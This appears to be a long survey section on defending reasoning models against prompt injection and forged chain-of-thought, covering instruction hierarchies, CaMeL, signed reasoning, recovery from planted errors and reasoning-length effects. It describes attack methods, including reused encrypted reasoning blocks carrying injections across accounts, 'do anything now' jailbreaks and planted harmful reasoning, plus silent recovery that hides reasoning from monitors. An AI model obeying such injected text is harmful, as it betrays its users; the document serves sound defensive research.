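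Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which source to obey when instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank system instructions first, then the developer's, the user's and finally any in tool outputs. They define the rule by starting with all possible responses and narrowing them down one role at a time:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

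C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, and B_i is the set still acceptable after applying those instructions. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should disregard the user's request. If the user instead asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both the system prompt and the request.

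During training, an attacker model repeatedly tried to write a low-ranking message that would make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had broken the rule. Guo and colleagues then paid people to attack the model, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after. On an internal set of prompt injections, the model's score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00.

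The model got its perfect score on a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished model on their own tasks, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. The model's training also made it slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

This defence covers instructions that conflict with those from a higher-ranking source. The ranking doesn't include the reasoning role, so it protects against forged reasoning only if the model uses the tag around the text to identify its source. Ye and colleagues misled GPT-5-Mini, among other models, with forged reasoning, so the newly trained version is a good candidate for the same test. The ranking also doesn't protect against false information, such as a web page that says the shop opened 13 boxes of pens instead of 12, because that claim doesn't contradict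 any instruction.

#### Marking data inside the model

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, make the source part of how the model represents each token. A language model first turns a token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Normally, a word has the same embedding in an instruction as in a document. ASIDE divides the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

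(a, b) → (−b, a)

Instruction embeddings stay unchanged. The surrounding software determines which text is data, so nothing written in a document can change how the model receives that document.

Zverev and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters after standard instruction training that included no attacks. The comparison models had tags around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. On average, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections hidden in text and from 45% to 36% on another. The tests used single exchanges, not agents that read many documents and use tools.

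ASIDE gives the model a signal about the source of text that an attacker can't imitate, which addresses the weakness found with role probes. But it distinguishes only instructions from data. The rotation, like a tool tag, also presumably doesn't carry over when the model paraphrases a document in its chain of thought. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could mark more than two levels of trust, but leave this to future work.

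#### Signed reasoning

Some commercial services protect the model's reasoning by encrypting it before sending it to the customer's software. The software returns it with the next request, so the provider doesn't have to store it. According to AWS's documentation page *Thinking encryption*, the service uses a signature field to verify that Claude generated the returned reasoning. Claude draws on its reasoning when it writes the final response, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation. Someone who could alter the reasoning might therefore also alter the response.

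The cryptographer Matthew Green tested these blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces rejected blocks whose encrypted contents he had changed, but accepted unchanged blocks from other conversations and even other customers' accounts. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed that reused blocks could carry an injection into another user's session. After informing the providers, they could no longer repeat their attacks. They recommend tying each block to its user and conversation.

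Encryption and signatures guard against tampering with the real reasoning field. They can't protect against a web page written to sound like reasoning, because that text isn't presented as a signed block. A valid signature also shows only that the model wrote the reasoning. If the model copied a false claim from a web page into its reasoning, the provider would sign that too.

#### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

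CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what untrusted text can affect even if it misleads a model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in their latest email. A planning model, which is given the request but not the email, writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the payee, and makes the payment. A second model reads the email and supplies those details, but it can't use tools or change the program.

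*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool use. The rules could block a payment to an account that appears only in the email. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing everyday tasks with tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and says CaMeL improved security much more than three simpler defences, one of which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

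This design largely removes the conflict between dependence and resistance for the planning model. Untrusted text doesn't enter its chain of thought, so its actions can follow that reasoning closely. Forged reasoning in the email might still mislead the second model, but that model can't add a step to the plan.

It can still return a wrong amount, and a plausible wrong amount might satisfy every rule. The protection is even weaker when the user wants only an answer. If someone asks how many pens are left according to a web page, a false number on that page can make the answer wrong even though the assistant takes no action that a security rule would block.

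## How models recover from wrong or irrelevant steps

A model can still answer correctly after a false number from a web page gets into its chain of thought, because it can reject the number or work around it. The recovery term, r, in the rough formula is how often this happens. Researchers have measured it at close to 100% in some experiments, while in others bad text in the chain removed most of a model's accuracy. Some models appear in both sets of results.

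### Disturbing a chain partway through

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model could solve. They took each model's own correct chain, cut it off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes at the cut:

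- Two changes were harmless. Another model added one correct step, or reworded the whole chain so far while keeping its content.
- Two added noise. Random characters made the latest step unreadable, or a paragraph from Wikipedia replaced it.
- Three could mislead the model. Another model added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic replaced the latest step.

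The original model then continued each altered chain eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations. The main score, majority robustness, is the share of altered chains for which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer.

Most models scored close to 100% for most changes to the chain of reasoning. Larger models generally did better, and changes near the start of the chain did more damage. Repeated errors did little harm to the stronger models. Von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into models' reasoning on logic problems, letting the model write a paragraph of its own between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy stayed above 99%. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94% after one wrong step to 85% after five, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 63% to 46%.

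Models often expressed doubt just after a change to their reasoning. When a paragraph about slavery interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait", noted that the paragraph was off topic and went back to the problem. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. But the share was only slightly higher in chains that reached the right answer than in those that didn't, so doubt doesn't guarantee recovery.

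Rewording had the opposite effect. Only 7% of the reworded sentences expressed doubt, and the models then expressed doubt in only 8% of their own sentences. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that rewording does harm by removing the doubt that helps models recover. That is plausible, but rewording altered all the reasoning up to that point, while the other changes altered only one step. A language-model judge also found that between 2% and 8% of the reworded chains no longer matched the original reasoning.

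To test the effect of doubt more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" immediately after a change to the model's reasoning. On logic problems, when the change came 10% of the way through the reasoning, this raised majority robustness by 3 points if the change was a rewording and by 20.5 points if it was the opening of an unrelated reasoning chain. The gain was only 1 point after a wrong step, probably because most models already recovered from wrong steps.

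Recovery can add a lot of text. Inserting the Wikipedia paragraph made chains more than 200% longer on average, not counting the paragraph itself. Increases of over 600% in two models raised that average, and the median increase was 158%. One of those two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so irrelevant text wasn't the only cause. In the other eight models, a wrong step lengthened the chain by only 9% to 32%. Rewording shortened the chains of seven models by up to 62%, but more than tripled the length of the other two models' chains.

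### Starting from a bad opening

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They are a different group from the one that built GSM-DC. They planted text at the start of the chain and let the model continue. The text was uninformative rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or reasoning that got the real question wrong. In the pen problem, the altered version might have boxes of 8 pens instead of 6. The main tests used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and coding questions.

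Before inserting the passages into the models' reasoning, the researchers asked the models to judge them. The large models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at recognising a wrong solution to the right question. This task is easier than noticing a problem unprompted, because the researchers told the models what to look for, such as whether the passage solved a different question.

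Models that recognised a bad passage did not necessarily recover from it. Every kind of planted opening lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. When the opening was short and irrelevant (the first tenth of a reasoning chain about another question), larger models did worse than smaller ones, and the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The same pattern appeared in two other families of models. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to continue in line with the text they had been given.

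They also read 30 failures and 30 successes of the largest model after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of the failures, the model continued in the manner of the irrelevant passage. It expressed doubt at least once in 29 of the failures, but only about details of the wrong problem and never about whether it was solving the right one. In 16 of the successes, the model identified partway through the chain that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 others, it solved the real question only in its visible reply, and the remaining 5 were lucky guesses.

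Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the text was a wrong solution or a full chain of reasoning about the altered question. Even then, accuracy was at most about half its normal level.

Inserting harmful text gave a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues gave models a harmless user question, then inserted a harmful question and a short argument for answering it into the model's chain of thought. The smallest model in each of the three families resisted this best. When the attack was in the user's message instead, the larger distilled models resisted better, so resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to the other.

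### Why the results differ

Five of the models are the same in both experiments, so a difference in models is unlikely to be the explanation. The designs differ in several other ways:

| | Changes partway through | Planted openings |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 10% to 90% of the way through | The very start |
| Amount of bad text | Usually one step | From a tenth of a chain to a whole one |
| Rest of the chain | The model's own correct reasoning | Nothing |
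| Problems | Only those that every model had solved | Included some that the models couldn't solve |

Where the disturbance occurs in the chain probably matters a great deal. A model disturbed partway through can look back at its own correct start, which usually restates the question. After a planted opening, nothing in the chain is helpful, and the model can recover only by going back to the prompt. The results of von Recum and colleagues look more like those of Yang and colleagues where the two designs are closest. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening 10% of the way through raised majority robustness by 20.5 points, so it must have been below 80% before. At 90% of the way through, the gain was 6.7 points.

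Length matters too, at least for smaller models, which recovered better from shorter irrelevant passages. A full-length wrong chain also tends to end with a stated answer, leaving the model little to do except repeat it, much as Garcia's small models copied the last line of a chain. After a single wrong step, most of the reasoning remains to be done, and each further step is another chance to detect the mistake.

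Von Recum and colleagues object that planted openings are less realistic because the model wrote none of the chain. Their results suggest that who wrote the chain matters little. When continuing altered chains written by any of three models, QwQ-32B scored 97% to 99%, and the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 65% to 68%. But these chains were all correct up to the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether authorship matters when the earlier reasoning is poor.

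The choice of problems in the first design also makes recovery more likely. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve a problem, a much larger one may not need the chain. Von Recum and colleagues chose such problems so that any wrong answer was more likely to come from the change. But Jia and Mu found that planted errors spread more on tasks that models are worse at, and this selection excludes most of those tasks. Difficulty can't explain everything, because larger models also had more trouble with short irrelevant openings on the easier question sets.

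Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, though it would be fairly easy to insert the passages from Yang and colleagues at several points in a model's own chain, on both easy and hard problems. Until someone does, neither recovery rate is a safe estimate for an agent that reads web pages. A page usually arrives after the model has started the user's task. That is closer to the changes made partway through a chain, but a page may be much longer than one step.

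### Which errors are hardest to recover from

Some kinds of error reduce accuracy far more than others. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, either intact or altered, and asked them to finish it. They tested each of five alterations on 100 problems. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, on average and for two of the models.

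| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Changed units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

Model size helped most with wrong arithmetic. Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy on altered solutions by its accuracy on intact ones, and fitted a line to these ratios. With each tenfold increase in parameters, the ratio rose by about 0.19 for wrong arithmetic but by less than 0.01 for irrelevant additions, which even small models handled well. The sizes of the closed models are guesses, and a loss of a few points on only 100 problems could be due to chance.

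This fits the earlier point that a planted error usually replaces a correct step, while a distractor leaves the correct steps in place. The false claim attributed to the author may likewise have done little harm because the correct equation was still next to it.

The test of irrelevant additions was probably too easy. The altered text kept the whole correct solution, and the published example includes the final answer. Ministral 3B got 99% of these problems right even with the intact text, compared with 78% to 86% in the other four tests, so the text may have revealed many of the answers. The results for units are also hard to interpret because the altered step usually gives a correct quantity in a different unit, such as seconds instead of minutes, and some of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer.

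Models recover from an error much less often when it has been repeated. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct chains of thought and let the model continue. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered 95% of the time when the changed number had already appeared correctly in the question or the chain. It recovered 79% of the time when the number was the result of a new calculation, but only 26% of the time when the wrong result appeared twice. A model would presumably also find it harder to reject a false claim from a web page once it had repeated the claim.

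Reasoning training doesn't improve recovery on every task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families when a tool returns a fault. The reasoning models detected the fault about 9 percentage points less often and changed their next action about 10 points more often, but were no better at recovering. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on visual puzzles, but less often on a logic test.

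### Explicit and silent recovery

A model can recover from a planted error such as "12 times 6 is 82" explicitly, by correcting it in the chain of reasoning, or silently, by leaving it uncorrected and still giving the correct final answer, 52. A test that grades only final answers counts both as successes, but the chain explains the answer only when the model corrects the error explicitly.

Yee and colleagues read the continuations by hand to separate what they call faithful and unfaithful recovery. The table labels these "visible" and "hidden" and shows the results on GSM8K when they raised a calculated number by 1 or by 101.

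| Model | Error | Recovered | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus recovered from small errors at fairly similar rates, but a reader could see how GPT-4 recovered in about half of all cases and could almost never see how Claude did. All three models recovered more often from large errors, which are easier to notice. GPT-4 was the only model in which most of this increase came from recoveries visible in the text.

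The visible category includes explicit recovery, but also cases in which the model redid the calculation, or gave the right number straight after the error, without commenting on the mistake. These are the same borderline cases that made Jia and Mu's labels unreliable. *Fragile Thoughts* gave models a partial solution in which 40 minus 7 was 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled the 89 a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes, then used 33 without mentioning the 89. Mistral's chain supports its answer, but a reader has to find the discrepancy alone.

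Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and hidden recovery have distinct mechanisms, because changes to the error or the context affected them differently. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since each response can belong to only one category and a rise in one leaves less room for the other. The finding still matters to anyone who reads chains, because a model can become more reliable without its reasoning becoming easier to follow. When the researchers scrambled ten characters earlier in the chain, Claude's total recovery on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, while its visible recovery fell from 3% to 1%.

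Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes raised the rate of visible recovery on GSM8K from 3% to 16% for Claude and from 52% to 65% for GPT-4.

These models are old and were not trained to write long chains, but silent recovery also occurs in reasoning models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K problems with a planted error, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer without correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it explicitly in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B made explicit corrections more often, with 43% explicit and 20% silent recovery on GSM8K, and 82% explicit and 11% silent recovery on harder maths. The high scores that von Recum and colleagues report may therefore include many silent recoveries, because their measure counts right answers whether or not the chain rejects the change.

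### Whether explicit recovery satisfies both goals

In principle, explicit recovery satisfies both safety researchers and users. Once the model has written that 12 times 6 is 72, the answer can follow from the corrected step, so dependence stays high. The wrong step doesn't affect the answer, and a monitor can see both that step and the reason for rejecting it. In the rough formula, r rises and d doesn't fall.

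Silent recovery reaches the same answer by making it depend less on the written chain of thought. If a model can ignore the wrong 82 without saying so, it may also be able to ignore a correct 72, so a monitor learns less from reading the chain.

This argument assumes that the written correction affects the answer. The model might have settled on 52 before writing anything, in which case writing "that should be 72" made no difference. Researchers could check by deleting the correction, blocking any new one and asking for the answer. If the model still answers 52, the correction wasn't necessary. Counting words like "wait" isn't enough, because the doubt has to be about the actual error, and 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read contained an expression of doubt.

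Explicit recovery also requires something to check the bad step against, and a model has nothing to use when a web page is the only source for a false number. It is then most useful for the model to record in its chain of thought that the number came from the page. The answer will still be wrong, but a reader will know where to look for the error.

Too much checking would also be a problem, because models could waste effort or abandon correct steps, though in one example from von Recum and colleagues a model questioned a correct step and then accepted it. A model also does not need to comment on every irrelevant sentence it reads. If its reasoning never mentions the blue caps in the pen problem and arrives at 52, it has nothing to recover from.

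### Training models to override a bad opening

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, directly trained models to recover from flawed reasoning with a method called RECAP. They first showed that a planted opening can steer a model. When a distilled model with 32 billion parameters had to continue from 200 words written by a much less safe model, it answered 35% of harmful requests safely, down from 72%.

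RECAP uses such openings during reinforcement learning:

1. For a harmful request, the researchers plant up to 500 words of reasoning that goes along with it. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, they plant reasoning that leads to a refusal.
2. The model continues the chain and writes a response. It does this 16 times for each request.
3. A scoring model rates only the final response, for safety or for helpfulness.
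4. The update favours responses that scored above the group's average, within limits on how far a single update can go. It leaves out the planted words, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

A model that follows the planted reasoning gets a low score. Only about half of the safety requests have a planted opening, so the model also learns to begin well by itself. The training set also includes ordinary maths problems. The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without planted openings, both on a model with 8 billion parameters.

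| Test | Planted opening | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | Yes | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | No | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe responses to disguised harmful requests | No | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful responses to harmless requests | No | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Correct answers in maths | No | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The benefit therefore extends beyond planted openings and didn't come from refusing everything. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount on planted openings and disguised requests. Peng and colleagues also tried planting safe reasoning before harmful requests, which worked worse than planting nothing. The model could then get a high score by following the opening, without learning to correct one.

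RECAP made models question their own reasoning more often. On disguised harmful requests without a planted opening, 74.2% of the reasoning chains contained some self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. When there was a planted opening, 69% of the first self-reflections came after the first quarter of the model's own text, so the model wasn't merely reacting to the end of the planted words.

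RECAP's reward does not require explicit recovery. A refusal gets the same score whether the chain objected to the planted plan or continued it. Explicit objections probably become more common because a model that has written one is more likely to go on to a safe response. This advantage depends on the response following the chain, so the reward should favour explicit recovery more strongly in models that depend more on their chains. A model that often ignores its chain can earn the same reward without writing an objection.

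One of Peng and colleagues' tests suggests that RECAP strengthens silent recovery as well. They replaced the entire chain with harmful reasoning and made the model respond immediately, so it could not write a correction in the chain. The models trained with RECAP still gave safe responses 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. This protects very well against an attacker who controls the chain, but it means the response almost always went against the reasoning before it. The visible reply may explain the refusal, which makes it less obscure than an unexplained 52, but a monitor that reads only the chain would still predict the wrong behaviour.

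For harmful requests, this independence may be useful, because the request alone usually shows that the model should refuse. A planted error such as "12 times 6 is 82" is different, because the model has to find the faulty step and correct it. Peng and colleagues planted no errors in maths problems during training, and they leave open which flawed maths chains would teach a model to recover. They also didn't train on irrelevant text, so RECAP's results don't show whether a model would learn to ignore a distractor, or whether it would explain why it did.

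## Whether longer reasoning protects or exposes a model

Longer reasoning gives a model more room to recover from a bad step, but also more chances to take up a distractor or an attacker's instruction. In the rough formula, length can raise both recovery and uptake. To take invented numbers, if longer chains doubled uptake from 0.20 to 0.40, recovery would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.75 to keep the share of uncorrected cases at 0.10.

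### Distractors in very easy questions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest tasks, you have an apple and an orange, and the model must work out how many fruits you have despite one to five distractors in the prompt. The answer is always 2. The distractors are either mathematical statements, such as a probability, or snippets of Python code.

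The researchers studied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason, using keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a maximum number of tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used a built-in effort setting instead. In the natural setup, they didn't mention length. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank across all questions.

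With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when its reasoning was short, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both the natural and controlled setups. With code distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five mathematical distractors, but hardly changed in the controlled setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter chains of reasoning. With code distractors, its accuracy improved at a higher effort setting.

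In these chains, the model often focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and answered incorrectly. It tried to use everything in the prompt, which in the pen problem would mean finding a use for the eight blue caps.

Adding irrelevant text doesn't always make a model less accurate. One question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when more distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

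In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this, probably because it could then check its guesses against them.

These drops in accuracy are far from universal. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM8K and on GSM-IC, which adds an irrelevant sentence to school math problems. The tasks they designed are unusual because counting two pieces of fruit needs almost no reasoning, so a longer chain mostly adds chances to make a mistake.

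### When length is a symptom

Harder questions tend to produce longer chains of reasoning, so a correlation between long chains and wrong answers doesn't show that the length caused the errors. Suppose a model writes 200 words on easy problems and gets 95% right, but writes 2,000 words on hard ones and gets 50% right. Across all its answers, accuracy would fall as length increased, even if another 500 words would have helped on every problem. Similarly, *Lost in the Noise* found that models wrote more and scored lower when distractors resembled the question, but this doesn't show that the extra writing lowered their scores.

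The natural setup removes this problem, since each rank contains one response to every question, but it still can't show what caused the errors. One response to a question may be longer than another because the model got distracted. For example, a model that starts multiplying the number of fruit by a probability writes more than one that answers 2. DeepSeek R1's results fit this explanation, since its accuracy fell steeply only when the model chose the length itself.

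The controlled setup is closer to an experiment because the researchers set the reasoning budget before the model starts, so Claude Opus 4's lower accuracy there is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm. But a request to "ultrathink" about an apple and an orange may suggest that the question has a catch, and the requested budget only modestly affected the actual length of the reasoning. A cleaner test would stop a single chain of reasoning at several points and make the model answer each time. If it answered 2 early on and something else later, the reasoning in between would have caused the error.

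### More reasoning against attacks

The evidence on attacks is more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning, without training them to resist the attacks.

In the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained a marked section that the model was supposed to ignore, and the attacker could write almost anything there. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. One attack filled the section with examples of the desired wrong answers. It succeeded more often with more examples, but for any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

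The attack success rate didn't always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to multiply its answer by seven, a little more reasoning at first made the attack succeed more often. Zaremba and colleagues think the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern with very little reasoning. A model may therefore need some reasoning before a complicated attack can mislead it, and more reasoning to reject the attack.

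The models also read web pages that contained the answer to a question along with injected commands to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. The attacker added commands but didn't change the facts on the page, so this doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help against a page with false facts, such as the wrong number of boxes of pens.

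People also found models harder to attack when the models reasoned longer. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, ranging from 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers retried attacks that had worked at one level, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

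Longer reasoning helped little when it was unclear what the rules allowed. On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned, often by rewording the request so that answering it might not break any rule. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but only if the model already knows the rule and can tell instructions from data. Forged reasoning works when a model fails to tell where text came from, so more reasoning may not help much against it.

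An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. One "think less" prompt made o1-mini easier to mislead but had much less effect on o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but that would catch only attacks that shorten it.

### When the chain itself can do harm

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing. They make the model answer when its chain reaches a set length, and if it tries to stop sooner, they add "Wait" so that it continues.

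QwQ-32B was prompted not to follow instructions planted in its data. It ignored about 35% of them with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped it recognise and obey the rule. With larger budgets, the model also protected secret keys in the prompt more often, but models refused harmful requests at about the same rate whatever the budget.

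Part of the gain may reflect how badly a model does when interrupted. After 100 tokens, it may not yet have considered the rule about planted instructions. The added "Wait" could also contribute, since expressing doubt sometimes helps models recover.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues graded the chains instead of the answers. They counted a failure whenever a chain contained malicious material, whatever the model finally answered. By this measure, the robustness of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They give a simple reason. If every token has at least a probability p of being malicious, then for a chain of L tokens:

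P(at least one malicious token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented p of 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real reasoning chains may not follow this pattern, because a model that has dismissed an injected instruction may have no reason to mention it again.

The harm from unwanted material in a reasoning chain depends on what the attacker wants. If users can read the chain, a secret key that appears in it has leaked, even if the answer omits it. Hiding the chain helps, but participants in a public contest still extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models. Wu and colleagues consider the result less worrying for prompt injection, because attackers usually want to change the model's output. A chain might contain the injected text only because the model is explaining why it won't obey, which would be useful for a monitor to see. On average across the 12 models,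 longer reasoning put more injected material into the chains but made the answers less likely to follow it, which is consistent with recovery rising faster than uptake.

Recovery may come too late when a model can use tools while it reasons. If it sends an email halfway through its chain and then rejects the instruction to send it, the email has still gone out. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their chains. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The perfect score is weak evidence of safety because 100 tokens leave little room to make any call, and the models had no real tools. The danger is still plausible for agents, and more reasoning wouldn't remove it unless the model checked before each action.

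*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning adds most to the robustness of models that are already fairly robust, for instance because their training included similar attacks. If so, developers can't rely on long reasoning as a substitute for that training.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compares three open reasoning models with three similar models that don't reason at length, using 35 sets of attack prompts in seven categories. The attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others.

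This small advantage depends on the mix of attacks. Almost half of the sets were versions of one jailbreak, which asks the model to play a character that can "do anything now". If each of the seven categories counts equally, the order reverses, and attacks succeed 45.1% of the time against the reasoning models and 44.4% against the others.

The differences within categories were much larger. Reasoning models produced code for attacking other people's web browsers in 4.4% of cases, compared with 33.1% for ordinary models. But an automated method that keeps refining its attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time on reasoning models and 30.8% on ordinary ones. The direction of that gap varied between model pairs, as the method's success rate rose from 3.7% on DeepSeek's ordinary model to 81.5% on its reasoning model, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama pair.

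Krishna and colleagues suggest that some reasoning models over-interpret everything in the prompt, much as Claude Opus 4 did with the fruit. Their comparison can't isolate that habit because the paired models differed in other ways. The Llama reasoning model came from a different company than its ordinary counterpart and had 49 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and the ordinary Qwen model was a coding specialist. Safety training may also have differed within each pair.

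### Claude with thinking on and off

Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off avoids most of these differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes such a comparison for two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models had no additional safeguards against prompt injection.

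| Test | Opus 5, thinking on | Opus 5, thinking off | Sonnet 5, thinking on | Sonnet 5, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the six comparisons. The clearest benefit was for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, where thinking cut the rate by about half. Against the original attacker, thinking appeared to hurt Sonnet 5, with about 24 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts instead of 12. In computer use, Opus 5's failures all came from one scenario with thinking on and from four with thinking off, so a few scenarios could account for much of the difference.

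The coding results for Opus 5 are harder to interpret because a safety classifier sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test against the original attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the valid responses attributed to Opus 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model in that test, so its results are better evidence of the effect of thinking.

These figures also correct an earlier mistake. Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in previous system cards had used thinking, because the default setting had changed, so the comparisons for those models in the earlier cards are unreliable.

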